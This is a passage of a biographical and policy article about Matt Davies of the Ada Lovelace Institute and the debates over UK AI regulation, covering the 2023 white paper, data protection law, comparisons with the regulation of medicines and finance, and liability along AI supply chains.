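# Matt Davies: career and work on UK AI policy at the Ada Lovelace Institute

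## Career, posts and co-authors

Matt Davies is a British policy researcher who works on how governments should regulate and shape artificial intelligence. They work at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body on data and AI, which gives their current title as Economic and Social Policy Lead. They were previously its UK Public Policy Lead. The AI Data Analytics Network, a conference organiser, gives that title to Nuala Polo on its speaker page for Polo, a former civil servant who worked on AI assurance (checks that an AI system is fit for its purpose).

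### Before the Institute

Davies has an undergraduate degree in History and English from Oxford and a master's in Philosophy from Birkbeck, University of London. *Matt Davies*, a staff biography from his former employer the Open Data Institute, lists both degrees and a job as project coordinator at Nesta, a British foundation that supports innovation.

Davies then held several jobs in the Labour Party, which was in opposition. They were a researcher for Chi Onwurah, an MP who spoke for the party on digital and science policy, and a political adviser to members of the Shadow Cabinet, the senior opposition politicians who each follow a government department. Davies also researched and developed policy for the party in several areas, and was part of the team that produced its 2019 general election manifesto. Davies later led consultation projects, including one for a paper on a green economic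 recovery.

Davies moved from Labour to the Open Data Institute, a non-profit that works on how organisations collect, share and use data, and was a Senior Policy Advisor there until December 2022. According to *Matt Davies*, a speaker biography from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he led projects on data for climate action and on new approaches to policymaking. One article from the period, *Tackling greenwashing through data assurance*, deals with companies that overstate their environmental record. Another, *Supporting 'bottom-up data institutions'?*, is about organisations through which people help manage data about themselves. Davies also contributed to several pieces whose titles refer to science fiction, such as *Le Guin and data questions*.

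### What the Ada Lovelace Institute is

The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds research on education, welfare and justice, announced the Institute on 27 March 2018 with £5 million in funding, as techUK (2018) reported the next day. techUK, the trade association of the British technology industry, was one of the founding partners. The others were three learned societies (the British Academy, the Royal Society and the Royal Statistical Society), two funders (Luminate and the Wellcome Trust), the Nuffield Council on Bioethics and the Alan Turing Institute, a national centre for data science and AI. The Institute still has its office at the Foundation's London address.

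The Ada Lovelace Institute's staff describe it as independent of government and the technology industry, and its funding mostly supports this. *Our funders* lists the Nuffield Foundation first, then additional funding from the Arts and Humanities Research Council, Luminate and the Health Foundation, and includes no technology companies. The separation is not total, because the research council distributes public money and a trade association helped found the institute, but neither fact shows that outsiders direct the research.

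Independence of funding is a different matter from having no position, and the Institute has positions. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Strategy 2025-28* (2025) opens with a note from its director, Gaia Marcus, who warns of "deregulatory headwinds worldwide". Among the obstacles that the strategy lists are slow governments, an "arms race" story about AI and an extreme concentration of market power in a few companies. It sets four objectives for the three years:

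- to explore how AI affects people and what "AI in the public interest" could mean to different communities
- to gather evidence on the use of AI where it touches people most, above all in the public sector, and to influence that use
- to evaluate and inform the incentives that lead organisations to manage AI risks
- to examine ways of redistributing power and opportunity across society.

The Institute states under the third objective that, at each point in the chain from developer to user, those best able to manage a risk should have both the incentive and the power to do so, a principle that recurs in Davies's field. The fourth objective concerns the dependence of governments and public services on a few large technology companies.

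The Institute brings together people who would not otherwise meet, such as officials, engineers, trade unionists and members of the public. It also produces research and uses the results to try to change policy. Depending on the project, its methods include a nationally representative survey of British attitudes to AI, interviews with officials and legal analysis by outside lawyers. Staff call their approach "sociotechnical", meaning that a technology and the setting where people use it shape each other, so a tool that performs well in a laboratory may still fail in a school or a hospital. The Institute says it shaped the governance of biometrics, the design of COVID-19 contact tracing and vaccine passports, and the EU's AI Act, but many other organisations lobbied on the same questions, and it is hard to isolate the effect of any one of them.

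### Two posts

None of the biographies of Davies says when they joined the Ada Lovelace Institute. Their Open Data Institute post ended in December 2022, and an Ada Lovelace Institute briefing from March 2023 lists Davies's work address as its contact. Judging from these dates, Davies probably started in the first three months of 2023. They were the Institute's UK public policy lead by July 2023, when PoliticsHome's *Government Warned Against Allowing Big Tech Firms To "Dictate" AI Policy* quoted them under that title in its coverage of the launch of a long report on British AI regulation. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), a shorter briefing for policymakers released with the report, also names Davies as the contact.

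Davies's UK post involved persuasion as well as research. According to IAPP, Davies was responsible for the Institute's "influencing and engagement strategy" on how Britain governs and regulates AI and data. That meant presenting the Institute's findings to officials, regulators and politicians who might act on them, and defending those findings in public. The AI Data Analytics Network describes Polo's duties in similar terms, but it calls the strategy "policy and engagement" and mentions only AI, while the older IAPP description also includes data.

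The date Davies moved to the present post is also uncertain. IAPP uses the old title on a page that lists Davies as a speaker at a 2024 conference on AI governance. The new title appears in the author note to *Code Dependency* (2026), a critique of the Labour government's AI strategy by Eleanor Shearer and Davies in the political journal *Renewal*. The journal's web page is dated 30 June 2026, but the article is clearly older. It describes the government's AI Security Institute, which dates from November 2023, as less than two years old, and uses the name the government gave the institute in February 2025. Shearer and Davies must therefore have finished the article in 2025. If the author note is as old as the article, Davies changed posts between the 2024 conference and late 2025. If the editors revised the note for the web, the change could have come as late as June 2026.

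As Economic and Social Policy Lead, Davies works in Society, Justice and Public Services, one of the Ada Lovelace Institute's four research domains. *Our work* lists the other three as covering law and policy, public participation, and emerging technology and industry practice. Davies's remit has moved away from the rules for AI itself, and Davies now helps develop the Institute's thinking on how public policy, public services and public institutions might have to change if AI use becomes widespread.

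Alongside this job, Davies is writing a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics. LSE gives its title as *Preserving "the alien thing": algorithmic intermediaries, capitalism, and human agency*, and its central problem as "gradual disempowerment", the fear that people could lose control of markets and democratic institutions as AI spreads through them. Davies lists Marxism, critical theory, and the philosophy of technology and of public policy among their research interests. In the academic year 2025-26 they taught on two LSE courses, on contemporary political theory and on the ethics of data and AI. They are also a guest lecturer on Cambridge's master's course in AI ethics and society. The Bennett School, Cambridge's public policy school, has a page on them, *Matt Davies*, which lists the same posts at the Institute but no appointment at the School.

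### Co-authors

Davies has published some work alone, including *A Lost Decade?*, an essay on Britain's industrial approach to AI published in March 2024 by the AI Now Institute, an American research group. Much of the longer work has co-authors, who vary by subject.

Davies's co-authors on regulation are colleagues with backgrounds in law or government. Michael Birtwistle is the Institute's Associate Director for law and policy. Birtwistle previously led the work on regulation at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, and advised on government publications about AI governance, according to IAPP's *Michael Birtwistle*. Birtwistle had earlier worked at NCVO, which represents charities, and at the Law Society, the professional body for solicitors. Julia Smakman is a Senior Researcher in the same team and studies AI governance in the UK and the EU. Tech Policy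 Press' *Julia Smakman* lists two master's degrees in law, one in public law from Amsterdam and one from LSE that focused on human rights and technology.

Davies has worked on industrial policy mostly with people outside the Institute. One is Jai Vipra, an AI policy researcher with more than eight years in the field, including at AI Now, the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain and IT for Change in India. Vipra's INET profile (*Jai Vipra*) also lists a master's in public policy from Oxford and doctoral research at Cornell on the social study of science and technology. Davies and Vipra have written two publications on public compute, which is computing capacity that a government funds or provides for uses it chooses. *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (Davies and Vipra, 2024) presented early findings in November 2024, and the full report, *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra,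 2025), followed in February 2025. They drew on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts and on two round tables with academics and campaigners.

The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, supported this research. Mozilla campaigns for what it calls "public AI" and has published its own criteria for the term. Davies and Vipra set out these criteria beside those of other groups, but used none of them to choose which government schemes to study. They included any scheme that spends public money on access to computing for particular groups, which is a looser test than Mozilla's.

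In April 2024, Davies wrote *The role of public compute* for the Ada Lovelace Institute's website with Eleanor Shearer and Mathew Lawrence of the think tank Common Wealth. Common Wealth researches and campaigns for "more democratic, participatory and egalitarian structures of ownership", according to the New Statesman's *The Policy Ask with Mathew Lawrence*. Its support for wider ownership is a matter of principle and predates its work on AI. Shearer is a Senior Research Fellow there and previously worked for the Institute for Government and the Tony Blair Institute. Lawrence founded and directs Common Wealth, and previously worked on the Commission on Economic Justice at the Institute for Public Policy Research, a centre-left think tank. His books include *Owning the Future*, written with Adrienne Buller, which argues for a radical restructuring of the economy.

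### The white paper approach

Davies's time in the UK post began at about the moment when the government settled its policy on AI. On 29 March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government presented a white paper, which in Britain is a formal statement of policy that often comes before legislation. In this case ministers did not intend to legislate, at least at first. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) instead set out five principles for existing regulators to apply, each in its own sector:

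- **Safety, security and robustness:** AI systems should work reliably and withstand attack.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability:** people should be able to learn when an organisation uses AI and, as far as the risk warrants, how the system reaches its results.
- **Fairness:** systems should not discriminate unlawfully or undermine people's rights.
- **Accountability and governance:** someone identifiable should answer for a system.
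- **Contestability and redress:** people should be able to challenge a harmful decision and obtain a remedy.

No Act of Parliament gave the principles legal force. Each regulator was to interpret them for its own field and enforce them with its existing powers. Ministers chose this design because they wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. They gave the example of a chatbot, which poses little danger when it summarises a long article but much more when it gives medical advice. They reasoned that a medical regulator would judge the second case better than a general AI authority would. They also feared that "rigid and onerous" legal requirements would hold back innovation and go out of date.

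The UK government acknowledged businesses' complaints that AI already fell under a patchwork of laws and that the lack of common rules made them uncertain. To help address this, it planned central functions within government to monitor the framework, assess risks across the economy, look ahead for new ones and help firms test products under supervision. It did not plan a new AI regulator. Ministers also expected to introduce a statutory duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, once Parliament had time. The duty would have required regulators, not companies, to consider the principles, while leaving them room for judgement. The government would not introduce it if monitoring showed that the framework worked without it.

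The previous government chose to rely on separate regulators for AI, and that approach has continued under Labour, which took office in July 2024. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" in its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. It found that many regulators deal with some AI harms but no single body co-ordinates them.

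## AI and data regulation: new legal powers or existing regulators?

### The case for existing regulators

The main argument for the white paper's approach is that the danger of AI depends on how people use it, and this is a good argument. Britain already has regulators for medicines, finance and communications, whose staff know their industries and have legal powers over the firms in them. A single AI authority would have to build that knowledge from scratch, and a hospital or bank would answer to two bodies about the same system.

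Ministers also had reason to worry about timing. ChatGPT was four months old when the white paper came out in March 2023, and a law written then would probably have focused on chatbots. The EU ran into this problem with its AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 without specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators had to add them during the negotiations. A regulator can revise its guidance in months, but Parliament may take years to amend an Act.

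In November 2025 Baroness Lloyd, a Labour technology minister, argued that existing regulators already cover AI according to the context in which it is used. Many Conservatives still share this view. In a June 2026 speech to the Lords, Lord Harper, who served in Sunak's government, opposed a single AI regulator and said existing regulators should apply a set of principles, balancing them against their duties on growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

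The claim that regulation deters companies is harder to test. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) argues that Britain depends on American and Chinese models, so it needs quick access to them. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. The higher EU figure fits the idea that heavier rules slow access, but Britain had no AI Act of its own, so something other than an AI statute must explain the British delays.

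### Davies's reply

Davies wrote *Regulating AI in the UK*, the long report that the Ada Lovelace Institute published in July 2023 as its main response to the white paper. The report credits Michael Birtwistle and Octavia Reeve with "substantive contributions".

Davies's disagreement with ministers was narrower than the press coverage suggested. Davies wrote that a context-based model could become a template for other countries, and did not ask the government to drop the white paper approach or set up a single AI regulator. But Davies doubted that principles without legal force would protect anyone when the regulators applying them had unequal powers and too little money. Davies also argued that the existing patchwork of regulation raised businesses' compliance costs and could put them off using AI.

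Davies drew on desk research, two round tables with experts, a legal analysis that the Institute commissioned from the law firm AWO, and a nationally representative survey. Round table participants included DeepMind, Hugging Face, the Trades Union Congress, the consumer group Which? and several regulators, though attendance did not mean endorsement. In the survey, which the Institute ran with the Alan Turing Institute, 62% of respondents said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, and 59% chose clear procedures for appealing to a human against an AI decision. Asked who should ensure that AI is used safely, 41% chose an independent regulator, the most common answer. These answers show that people want rules and someone to enforce them, but they do not settle whether Parliament should pass a new law, since a minister could reply that Britain already has both.

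Davies set three tests for the white paper approach: coverage, capability and urgency.

Coverage means the principles should apply across the whole economy. Davies found large areas with no regulator clearly in charge, including recruitment and employment, much of policing and education, benefits and tax administration, and retail. They asked ministers to explain who would apply the principles there, and suggested a "backstop regulator" as one option. They also proposed piloting an AI ombudsman, a free service that would take up individual complaints and pass on what it learned to government.

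A regulator's capability depends on its powers and funding. Regulators must put their statutory duties, which are set out in Acts of Parliament, ahead of principles that no Act contains, so they might have to ignore the principles when the two conflict. The government had itself reported that some regulators feared they had no legal basis for considering the principles at all. Regulators' powers also vary. A regulator cannot audit an AI system without the right to see its code and data, and education regulators cannot compel organisations to publish data. Davies wanted regulators to have a common set of powers, including power over developers before a product reaches the public. Davies also pointed out that regulating civil aviation, medicines or nuclear power costs tens of millions of pounds a year or more, and argued that AI regulation would need funding on a similar scale.

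They also thought the planned statutory duty was too weak. A regulator could satisfy a duty to "have regard" to the principles by writing a sentence about them in its annual strategy. Davies wanted to add a requirement to report progress to Parliament against set targets. Sunak's government left office without introducing any such duty.

On urgency, Davies dealt mainly with foundation models, the large AI models on which other firms build many products. A fault in such a model can carry over into every product built on it, and a regulator that sees only the finished product may be unable to reach the developer who could fix it. Ministers expected the first version of their framework in mid-2024. Davies thought that by then companies would have built the models into everyday services and bad practice would be harder to undo. Davies therefore wanted developers to report to government, at first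 voluntarily and later by law, on large new training runs, the data used, the results of internal audits and the supply chain.

### Where existing law gives out

AWO examined three hypothetical cases and asked the same five questions about each. In one, a worker's hours become shorter and less predictable after their employer installs an AI system to manage shifts.

Two general laws, the UK GDPR (which governs personal data) and the Equality Act, apply before the employer switches the system on. Both impose some requirements, but neither would fundamentally stop the employer from using the tool. No regulator covers employment as a whole, so enforcement falls to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which handles data protection, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. AWO thought they were unlikely to prevent the harm because both are short of information, powers and resources.

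The worker then has to find out what happened. Employment law gives them a right to a statement of pay, which shows that they earned less but not how the system allotted the shifts. If they work it out, they then need a legal claim. The Equality Act helps only if the system disadvantaged them because of a protected characteristic such as sex or race. The Employment Rights Act covers some harms if the employer dismisses them, provided they have the right employment status. A worker who keeps the job and cannot show discrimination has no claim for worse conditions alone. They could still sue over any breach of data protection law, but AWO judged such a claim impractical for an individual.

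AWO's ratings for the three cases were as follows.

| Question | Shift management | Mortgage check using biometric data | Benefits advice chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law impose requirements in advance? | Limited | Medium | Low |
| Would a regulator prevent the harm? | Unlikely | Medium | Very unlikely |
| Could the person discover and prove it? | Low to medium | Poor | Poor |
| Is there a legal right to redress? | Medium | Good | Medium |
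| Can the person enforce it in practice? | Impractical | Practical | Practical |

The mortgage column supports the government's position as much as Davies's. The Financial Conduct Authority has strong powers over lenders, and a rejected applicant can complain to the Financial Ombudsman for free and without a lawyer. Where Britain has a well-equipped sector regulator, the white paper's approach can work roughly as ministers described. Even the benefits claimant has a usable appeal route, although it may not cover all their losses. The analysis is therefore stronger evidence that protection is uneven than that it fails in general.

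AWO's legal judgements concern hypothetical cases that the Institute chose, so they cannot show how often such harms occur. AWO also assumed that Parliament would pass the data protection bill it was then considering, but the bill never passed.

An ombudsman would make it cheaper for the shift worker to complain, but would not itself create new rights. Davies therefore paired the proposal with a review of the UK GDPR and the Equality Act, to find out where people affected by AI needed stronger protection.

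### The data protection bills

A policy of relying on existing law works only if that law stays in place. In March 2023, the same month as the white paper, the government introduced a new version of its Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which would have loosened one of the main laws that apply to AI. Ministers wanted to reduce businesses' compliance costs.

The most important change for AI concerned Article 22 of the UK GDPR. With a few exceptions, it barred organisations from making decisions with "legal or similarly significant" effects on a person by automated means alone. The bill would have let organisations automate many more of these decisions if they provided safeguards, such as a way to contest the result. The Ada Lovelace Institute regarded this as a lower level of protection. For those decisions, an organisation would no longer have needed to find an exception before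 it started, and the person affected would have had to notice any problem and object.

The bill would also have reduced the records and risk assessments that organisations must keep, and limited the ICO's freedom to issue guidance independently of government. People need those records to prove what an AI system did to them. Davies called the changes "a serious misstep" and made rethinking them the first of the report's 18 recommendations.

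The bill was still in the House of Lords when Sunak called the 2024 general election, and it fell when Parliament closed in May. Labour then brought in its own bill, which became the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025. The Act replaces Article 22 with rules close to those in the Conservative bill. The old restriction survives mainly for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. For most other decisions, an organisation may let a machine decide if it tells the person about the decision and allows them to comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act also defines a decision as solely automated when no human is meaningfully involved, which makes it harder for an organisation to avoid the rules by having someone approve the machine's results without looking at them.

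Davies's side lost most of the argument over Article 22. It did better on accountability because Labour left out the earlier plans to reduce impact assessments, though many other groups had also opposed those plans. A shift worker can now ask for human review if a decision about their hours counts as significant, but the Act did not create the AI ombudsman that might have helped them enforce that right.

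### Industry influence

At the webinar that launched the report, Davies said the government was "largely reliant on external expertise from industry" to understand both general trends and particular systems. Davies accepted that ministers must talk to companies, but saw a risk that they would fit regulation too closely to the needs of firms that already dominated the market. PoliticsHome also quoted Alex Davies-Jones, then a Labour shadow minister, who called for urgent action. She complained that the government was proposing no new AI law, an approach that Labour ministers later defended.

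Davies was describing dependence on industry for information. Davies did not name a policy that companies had changed, so the remarks are better read as a warning about capture than as proof of it. An obvious objection is that developers know most about their own models, and officials who avoided them would write worse rules. Davies proposed building expertise inside government. They suggested that the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new unit with £100 million in public money, should start a national record of AI harms, test models itself and track the use of computing power.

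The government did much of what was proposed on testing. The taskforce grew into the AI Security Institute (AISI), which has more than 100 technical specialists, according to the AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. But AISI tests models with the companies' consent, so what it knows still depends on what they agree to show it.

### Whether regulators have acted in time

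Davies and the government disagree mainly about whether regulators act soon enough without new duties and new money. Finance should be the easiest case for the white paper approach, because its regulators are strong and its ombudsman is free. Yet according to the law firm HFW's *AI in financial services*, the Commons Treasury Committee concluded in January 2026 that its regulators were not "doing enough" about AI, and criticised a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to harm.

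This counts against the claim that sector expertise leads to timely action, but it also suggests that a lack of legal powers is only part of the problem. Ministers can already bring technology suppliers that are critical to finance under regulatory oversight, and the committee wanted them to do so for AI firms by the end of 2026. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that they had not yet used the power at that point. A new Act would not have helped if ministers had not used its powers either.

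In other sectors the limits are more clearly legal. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications regulator, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that its powers over AI apply when an organisation deploys or uses a system, and only within the sectors that Parliament has assigned to it. Ofcom may therefore know that a fault began with a model's developer but have no general power to deal with it there. Members of an earlier House of Lords inquiry into language models had recognised this difficulty. They favoured proportionate regulation and accepted the emphasis on sector regulators, but wanted faster funding for the government's central teams and powers for some regulators to investigate and impose penalties, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*.

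In 2025 the Institute repeated its legal analysis with AWO, this time for AI assistants, which include the latest chatbots and agents that carry out tasks. The law of England and Wales offered "no meaningful protection" against the harms they cause, according to MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025). AWO worked through four scenarios and had difficulty finding an effective route to redress in any of them, according to the Institute's article in Tech Policy Press, *UK laws do not provide effective protection from chatbot harms*. As in 2023, the cases were hypothetical and the Institute, as the client, had a known position. Still, the result is worse for the government than the 2023 one, when AWO found at least one sector where the system worked reasonably well.

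On balance, the evidence supports Davies on the need for duties and funding. Regulators have been slow even where they are strong, and in several fields they lack the powers to act at all. It is unclear how many people have been harmed as a result, because Britain has no systematic record of the kind Davies proposed. The lack of one also makes it hard for ministers to show that the white paper's approach is working.

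### The law in late 2026

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the companies developing the most powerful AI models, but the planned bill was repeatedly delayed. In evidence published on the UK Parliament website, a witness told a parliamentary committee that the bill's scope would be very narrow and attributed the phrase "tomorrow's models, not today's" to the government.

Ministers instead turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services and their digital suppliers. It would, for instance, require firms to report a serious incident within 24 hours and give a fuller account within 72. In August 2026 it was still unclear how far the bill covered AI. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, proposed adding "an AI product or service" to one of its definitions in order to find out, according to the explanatory note on the UK Parliament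 website, whether language models and chatbots were already included.

The government's position changed in October. Narayan told Parliament on 12 October that Britain could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks of their own technology, and promised to consider how the bill could better protect essential services. A week later the government tabled an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's aim as understanding how AI security incidents happen and preventing them from happening again. Officials would settle the details later through consultation and secondary legislation, the rules that ministers make under an Act.

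According to Smith, the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require developers to run their own tests and penalise those that refuse. It could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Smith accepts that government has a role in managing AI risks but objects that ministers introduced such wide powers at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament little time to examine them. Smith also fears that more friction would delay British access to new models.

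The clause comes closer than anything before it to the power over developers that Davies asked for in 2023, but its purpose is much narrower. It concerns the security of essential services, so it would not normally cover an employer's shift-scheduling software or a biased recruitment tool.

The bill was not yet law at the start of December. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Lords were due to take the bill up again on 7 December.

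Meanwhile, MPs were pressing for more. In October the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It said it would assess the bill's proposed protections against what it heard (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, concludes that Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI and that AISI "is not a regulator". Companies cooperate with AISI voluntarily, so nothing guarantees that it will see a model before release, that it will learn of an incident, or that action will follow when its safety assessment differs from the company's.

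The committee, whose members come from the three largest parties, identified ten gaps. Several match what Davies had asked for three years earlier, including legal powers of access to models, compulsory incident reporting and better routes to redress. Others go further, such as a power to halt deployment and protection for whistleblowers. The MPs also argue that safety law need not come at the expense of growth, because people and businesses will not adopt AI they do not trust. Narayan has made a similar point about trust and adoption in evidence on the UK Parliament website, so the remaining dispute is more about what the law should contain than about whether safety harms the economy.

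The committee thinks a combination of measures may be needed, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, targeted legislation for known risks, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It also suggests a framework of digital rights with remedies, which is more likely than the cyber clause or the other measures to help someone like AWO's shift worker.

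## Lessons from medicines, finance and climate law, and who pays for harm

In *Mission critical* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that Britain already regulates medicines, aviation, banking and nuclear power, which are also complex and sometimes dangerous. This was its answer to another argument against a new AI law, that nobody understands the technology well enough to write one. The paper came out just before the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which was mainly about extreme risks from the most advanced models. The Institute thought this focus was too narrow. It argued that if ministers expected AI to transform the economy, they should govern it like other things the economy depends on.

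The Institute divided AI harms into four kinds and matched each with one that regulators already manage:

- Some harms come from the way a company makes its product, such as poor working conditions. Nuclear sites must limit their workers' exposure to radiation.
- Some are accidents. Drug companies must produce evidence that a medicine is safe and works before they can sell it.
- Some come from misuse. Banks must monitor transactions to prevent money laundering.
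- Some are systemic, meaning that a product works as intended and still damages society. Ofgem, the energy regulator, runs schemes to cut greenhouse gases from gas and electricity.

The Institute pointed out that every regulator it looked at is backed by an Act of Parliament and that none relies on companies' voluntary commitments alone, but it did not assess how well these measures work. It also put figures on Davies's earlier argument about funding. In 2022 Ofcom spent about £154 million and had some 1,100 staff, and the medicines regulator spent about £120 million, whereas the AI taskforce had a single sum of £100 million for 18 months. The comparison gives a sense of scale but doesn't show how much extra money AI would need, because those budgets cover everything the regulators do and, under the white paper approach, several of them would handle AI themselves.

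### Three regimes, six lessons

In *New rules?*, Smakman and Davies (2024) examined three British regimes more closely: medicines, financial services, and the control of carbon emissions under the Climate Change Act 2008. They commissioned outside experts to write a case study of each, using the same five questions: what the regulation is for, what mechanisms regulators use, how it produces public benefit, who along the supply chain carries the liability and the cost of compliance, and how limits on access have affected research and the size of the market. The experts held 28 interviews and three round tables with regulators, companies, academics, professional bodies and campaigners.

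Smakman and Davies drew six lessons, beginning with the need for independent regulators that have steady funding and statutory powers. British banks largely regulated themselves until 1979, and supervision stayed light until the crash of 2007-8. Government targets for cutting emissions achieved little before Parliament made them binding. Parliament passed the Medicines Act 1968 after thalidomide, taken by pregnant women, caused severe birth defects. From this history they concluded that waiting for evidence before regulating is a mistake, because regulators often need legal powers to collect the evidence. They also found that the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) gets most of its funding from industry. Interviewees feared that this left the agency open to pressure to approve drugs too quickly.

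They also want independent proof that AI products are safe and effective. A new medicine usually goes through at least three phases of trials, from a few healthy volunteers to large groups of patients, and regulators advise on which results count, such as survival after a set period. The Bank of England tests each year whether the largest banks could survive several serious shocks at once. Companies have some say in these measures, but regulators make the final decision.

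The most awkward lesson for ministers is that requiring regulators to promote growth can compromise safety without bringing much public benefit, as Smakman and Davies conclude. A 2021 Act made creating a favourable environment for industry an explicit aim of medicines regulation, and since 2023 the two main supervisors of financial firms have had to promote the sector's international competitiveness. Smakman and Davies's main figure is that about two-thirds of drugs approved through faster routes performed no better than existing alternatives. These drugs also had more safety problems and withdrawals.

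This evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. The figure measures the effect of faster approval, which regulators used long before 2021. A drug approved on less data is likely to produce more surprises whether or not the regulator has a growth duty. The finance duty was only a year old, and Smakman and Davies describe the conflict of interest there as "perceived". Their better example is Britain's deregulation from the 1960s to the 1980s to make London the largest financial centre, which brought growth and then instability. But that deregulation was government policy, not the result of a regulator's secondary duty.

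There is also a case for a growth duty, because regulators are blamed when a bad drug reaches patients but rarely when a good one arrives late. Financial regulators handle this tension by ranking safety and consumer protection above competitiveness. The issue has already come up in AI regulation. Michael Birtwistle told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025 that the government had asked regulators to explain how they would support growth, and had given some of them a legal duty to consider it.

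Smakman and Davies also recommend having several independent bodies that can check one another. The MHRA decides whether a company may sell a medicine, and NICE advises whether the NHS should buy it, so a company has to convince both. But having many regulators, as finance does, can make coordination harder, and the smaller ones may be easier for industry to influence.

Other sectors' experience of monitoring products after sale is mostly cautionary. Doctors and patients can report side effects to the MHRA, but an estimated 90% go unreported. Companies missed the deadline for 47% of the follow-up work required for European cancer medicines. Monitoring AI could be harder still, because developers may update a model several times a year, whereas a pill's composition stays the same. Smakman and Davies accept that government would have to learn over time what works.

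The last lesson is that people need an affordable way to complain and get a remedy. Here they return to an AI ombudsman, which Davies had proposed in 2023, and use the free Financial Ombudsman Service as their model.

### How far the comparison holds

The three sectors pose problems that a regulator of foundation models would also face. Outsiders struggle to see how the products work, new ones appear quickly, and in medicines and finance a few large companies have far more money than their regulators.

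The comparison with medicines is weakest on intended use. The MHRA approves a drug for particular conditions, and a trial can test whether it treats them. A foundation model may draft letters in one office and assess benefit claims in another, and no single trial could cover both. Supporters of the white paper approach could even cite the comparison in their favour, because the MHRA licenses each product for a specific use. However, that argument does not address faults that begin in the model, because the MHRA can trace problems back through a medicine's supply chain and most regulators of AI uses cannot do the same for a model.

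AI's benefits are also hard to measure. Climate officials count tonnes of carbon and bank supervisors count liquid assets, but Smakman and Davies acknowledge that it is unclear how AI will benefit people and society. Without an agreed measure, a regulator can test for some dangers but will struggle to decide whether a product's benefits outweigh them.

Strict approval requirements could also strengthen the largest AI companies. Clinical trials are so expensive that small drug developers commonly sell their discoveries, or themselves, to bigger firms. Smakman and Davies ask legislators to consider this risk for AI but do not say how to avoid it.

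Smakman and Davies chose the three regimes partly because journalists and politicians already cited them as models for AI. All three sectors are heavily regulated, so the study has no lightly regulated industry for comparison and cannot show what would have happened without the rules. They call their findings "necessarily partial" and do not treat any of the sectors as equivalent to AI.

Sarah Kiden, a researcher at the University of Southampton, gave the Joint Committee on Human Rights a reason to wait, citing an American professor's remark that it is sometimes good to be second because a country can watch what happens elsewhere. Birtwistle proposed dealing with the timing problem by passing a framework law, as Parliament had done for self-driving vehicles. The law would set up the institutions and their powers first, and the institutions would write detailed standards later. A framework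 law answers the worry about premature rules better than the history of medicines does, because Parliament would not need to know in advance what a safe model looks like.

### Liability along the supply chain

Regulation is meant to prevent harm. Liability, the legal duty to compensate someone for harm, determines who pays when prevention fails and gives companies a reason to be careful.

Smakman and Davies found no ready-made way to divide liability between the companies behind an AI system. The medicines sector has some of the strictest rules before sale but compensates injured patients badly. The manufacturer does most of the work before sale and is mainly responsible for monitoring afterwards. Interviewees thought an injured patient had very little chance of winning in court. All drugs have side effects, so it is hard to prove that one is defective or that somebody was at fault. The government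 set up schemes that paid people without proof of fault after thalidomide and after the NHS gave patients infected blood, but such schemes exist only for particular scandals.

Finance does better because it has an ombudsman and its regulators can fine or suspend individual senior managers who break conduct rules. Smakman and Davies suggest similar personal duties for people who develop AI. Climate law offers little guidance here because the 2008 Act binds public authorities, not companies.

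In an earlier Institute paper, *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, Brown (2023) argued that responsibility for a risk should depend on who can deal with it. An AI supply chain is the line of firms from data and model suppliers to the organisation that uses the finished system. A small British firm that sells a product built on someone else's model may be unable to inspect or correct that model. Brown wanted regulators to make companies pass information about a system down the chain and give customers a way to report faults back up it. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker says that a later Institute report, *Risky Business*, deals with how companies negotiate over AI risk in practice.

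### A worked example

Suppose a council uses an AI system to rank tenants' repair requests by urgency. A small firm built the system on a foundation model from a large developer. A tenant reports a loose handrail, the system ranks the request as minor, and no staff member checks it. The rail gives way and injures the tenant. A court values the injury at £60,000.

The best recent guide to such a case is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the statement, and the taskforce published the final version in July 2026. It does not bind the courts, and it excludes issues arising from public authorities' use of AI. That exclusion probably concerns the special law on public bodies, since the drafters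 use an NHS trust as an example, but it makes the council's position less certain.

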